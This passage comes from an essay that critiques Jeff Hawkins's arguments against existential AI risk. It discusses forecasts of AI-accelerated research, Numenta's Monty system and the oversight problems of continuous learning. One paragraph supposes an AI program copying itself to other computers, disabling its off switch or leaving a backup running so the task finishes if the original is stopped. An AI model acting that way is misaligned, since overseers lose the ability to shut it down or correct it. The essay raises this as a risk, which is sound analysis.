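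The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures to estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. That is roughly what the 80% estimate implies if the shares multiply, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

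All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. One of their simpler methods extends the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, and still reaches that point by the end of 2027. Another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and reaches it in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote the update quickly and that the employees' estimates may be too optimistic.

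Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the finding with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

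The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models, according to Lorica. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

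If the 1.7 figure is right, a 12-month generation would take about seven months, but that wouldn't show that an explosion has begun. Whether the next generation takes four months or seven depends on how much more the improved AI helps and how much harder the remaining problems are. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is a weaker finding than that progress will keep accelerating.

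The evidence also concerns deep networks, not machines modelled on the neocortex. A cortical machine that had to learn by handling objects might improve more slowly. But Hawkins presented his argument as a limit on intelligence in general, and AI research already fits that argument poorly.

### The dangers he accepts

Hawkins has warned about self-replication for more than a decade. In a talk in late 2014, he said, "The ability to self-replicate is dangerous," according to a summary quoted by Jurvetson. In a 2015 essay for the technology site Recode, he argued that machines based on the neocortex would neither replicate themselves nor cause an intelligence explosion. In Recode's *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), he and Dubinsky explained why people shouldn't fear a machine takeover.

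In his 2021 book, Hawkins separates replication, motivation and intelligence, and calls intelligence the most benign of the three. He writes that anything able to copy itself is dangerous, whether a biological virus or a computer virus. A rogue team could in theory build intelligent machines that wanted to replicate, but he thinks this is very unlikely and couldn't happen quickly. He also thinks drives such as a wish to dominate would appear only if people deliberately built them in.

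He also takes misuse seriously. He describes armed drones that need no human supervision and so could be deployed by the tens of thousands, and governments that use AI for propaganda and political control. He wants enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. He doesn't favour a ban on AI research, which he thinks would be hard to enforce and might deprive humanity of something it needs to survive.

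In his 2021 interview with Lex Fridman, Hawkins said he was "totally worried" about AI as a technology, and that he disagreed with others only about whether an AI system would create an existential risk on its own. Fridman suggested that companies would have a financial reason to build machines that reproduce. Hawkins answered that society should regulate them, and should never create a self-replicating system.

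He seems to have kept his main conclusion after ChatGPT was released. Sima's interview with him after the release is headlined *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, which matches his long-standing view.

### Can he accept these dangers and still deny existential risk?

Hawkins can consistently say that intelligence alone won't destroy humanity, while self-replication or human malice might. But he also concludes in his book that "we will not lose control" of intelligent machines. That is a much stronger claim because it depends on nobody making the dangerous additions, and we can't predict from a theory of the neocortex whether anyone will.

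Hawkins's view of misuse is harder to defend. He writes that a person who used intelligent machines for harm probably couldn't exterminate humanity. Yet he also thinks terrorists could do so with an engineered virus, and he expects intelligent machines to speed up science. If he is right about both, such machines could make such an attack easier. He could reply that the attackers would still need to do slow laboratory work, and he told Fridman that intelligent machines would help people understand and reduce such risks. Both replies have some merit, but neither shows that defenders would gain more than attackers.

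Hawkins's confidence about self-replication fits robots better than software. He told Fridman that nobody in the next 100 years would build a factory that finds its own materials and energy and makes new factories. But a program needs only access to another computer to copy itself. It might also do this without being designed to, for the same reason that a coffee robot might disable its off switch. A backup copy could finish the task if someone stopped the original.

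One of Hawkins's historical examples also counts against his argument. Critics compare humanity's position to that of indigenous peoples who met invaders who had better technology. Hawkins replies that greed and a desire for dominance drove the invaders, and that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did. He is right that those diseases killed without intelligence, but they also killed without greed or hatred, so a machine could be very destructive without any of the old brain's emotions.

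### What stops someone from adding drives?

Even if engineers can build machines without drives, someone else can add them. Hawkins assured Sam Harris that people don't do this, but *Nothing to worry about in AGI* replies that every culture believes this about itself until its norms break down. Computer viruses, Hawkins's own example, are a more direct answer because people do write them.

Neither Monty's open licence nor Numenta's patent pledge would prevent a programmer from giving the system dangerous goals, and Monty's design could even make this easier. The programmer could replace the component that sets the final goal without rebuilding the object models. Hawkins sees this separation of knowledge from goals as a reason for confidence, but it would help any programmer, careful or not.

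Viviane Clay expects openness to bring outside scrutiny, and Numenta plans to watch how others use the technology. Both might help people notice a dangerous version, but they can't stop someone from running one in private. Even if the project kept later versions closed, it couldn't recall the copies that people already have.

That matters little while Monty recognises objects such as mugs and spoons, and openness is useful if it keeps one company or government from controlling the technology. The risks could outweigh that benefit if Monty became much more capable. Because it needs little computing power, the agreements Hawkins wants would then be hard to enforce. Governments can look for large data centres, but they would struggle to find a dangerous program running on ordinary computers.

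### Can people inspect what the machine knows?

Monty's clearest safety advantage is that engineers can inspect and edit it, an advantage unrelated to the old brain. They can draw its stored model of a mug and see whether the handle is in the right place. If Monty makes a mistake, they can look up which hypotheses it considered and how much evidence each one had. They can also delete the mug model without affecting the spoon model, which is much harder in a deep network.

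This advantage could shrink as the system grows. The thousand-brains theory requires many models of each object, so to remove one piece of knowledge, engineers would have to find it in every module that had learned it. If each of 200,000 modules knew 77 objects, there would be 15.4 million models, and a person checking one every second without stopping would need about 178 days. Software could do much of this checking, but only if engineers could specify what to look for. That is easy for the shape of a mug but much harder for an abstract idea such as ownership.

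The advantage also comes more from Monty's engineering than from the theory of the neocortex. Montyll, the variant that uses HTM networks, stores knowledge in the connections between simulated neurons, which are harder to read than a list of points. Even a fully readable model shows only what a machine knows, not how it will use that knowledge.

### What if it keeps learning after release?

Hawkins says an intelligent machine must learn continuously, but continuous learning makes a machine harder to test. Copies of a language model have the same fixed weights, so tests of one apply to the others, at least when they run with the same instructions and tools. A thousand robots learning in different homes would gradually diverge from one another and from the version their makers tested. Someone could also teach a robot something harmful after it passed every test.

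Hawkins told Fridman that he knew what his machines would be able to do, just as he knows that a computer can't add a new register, one of the small storage units in its processor. The comparison works for the learning mechanism, which may stay the same for the machine's whole life, but not for what the machine learns or how it behaves as a result. Fridman made the related point that engineers understood how the systems that recommend posts on social media worked, but didn't foresee what they would do to society once millions of people used them.

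Monty's way of storing knowledge would help here too. An engineer could compare a robot's models before and after a month in someone's home and list everything the robot had added, which is much harder with a network whose weights have all shifted slightly. The makers could also require a review before a robot acted on new knowledge, or switch off learning in dangerous jobs. Both precautions would reduce the flexibility that Hawkins considers essential to intelligence.
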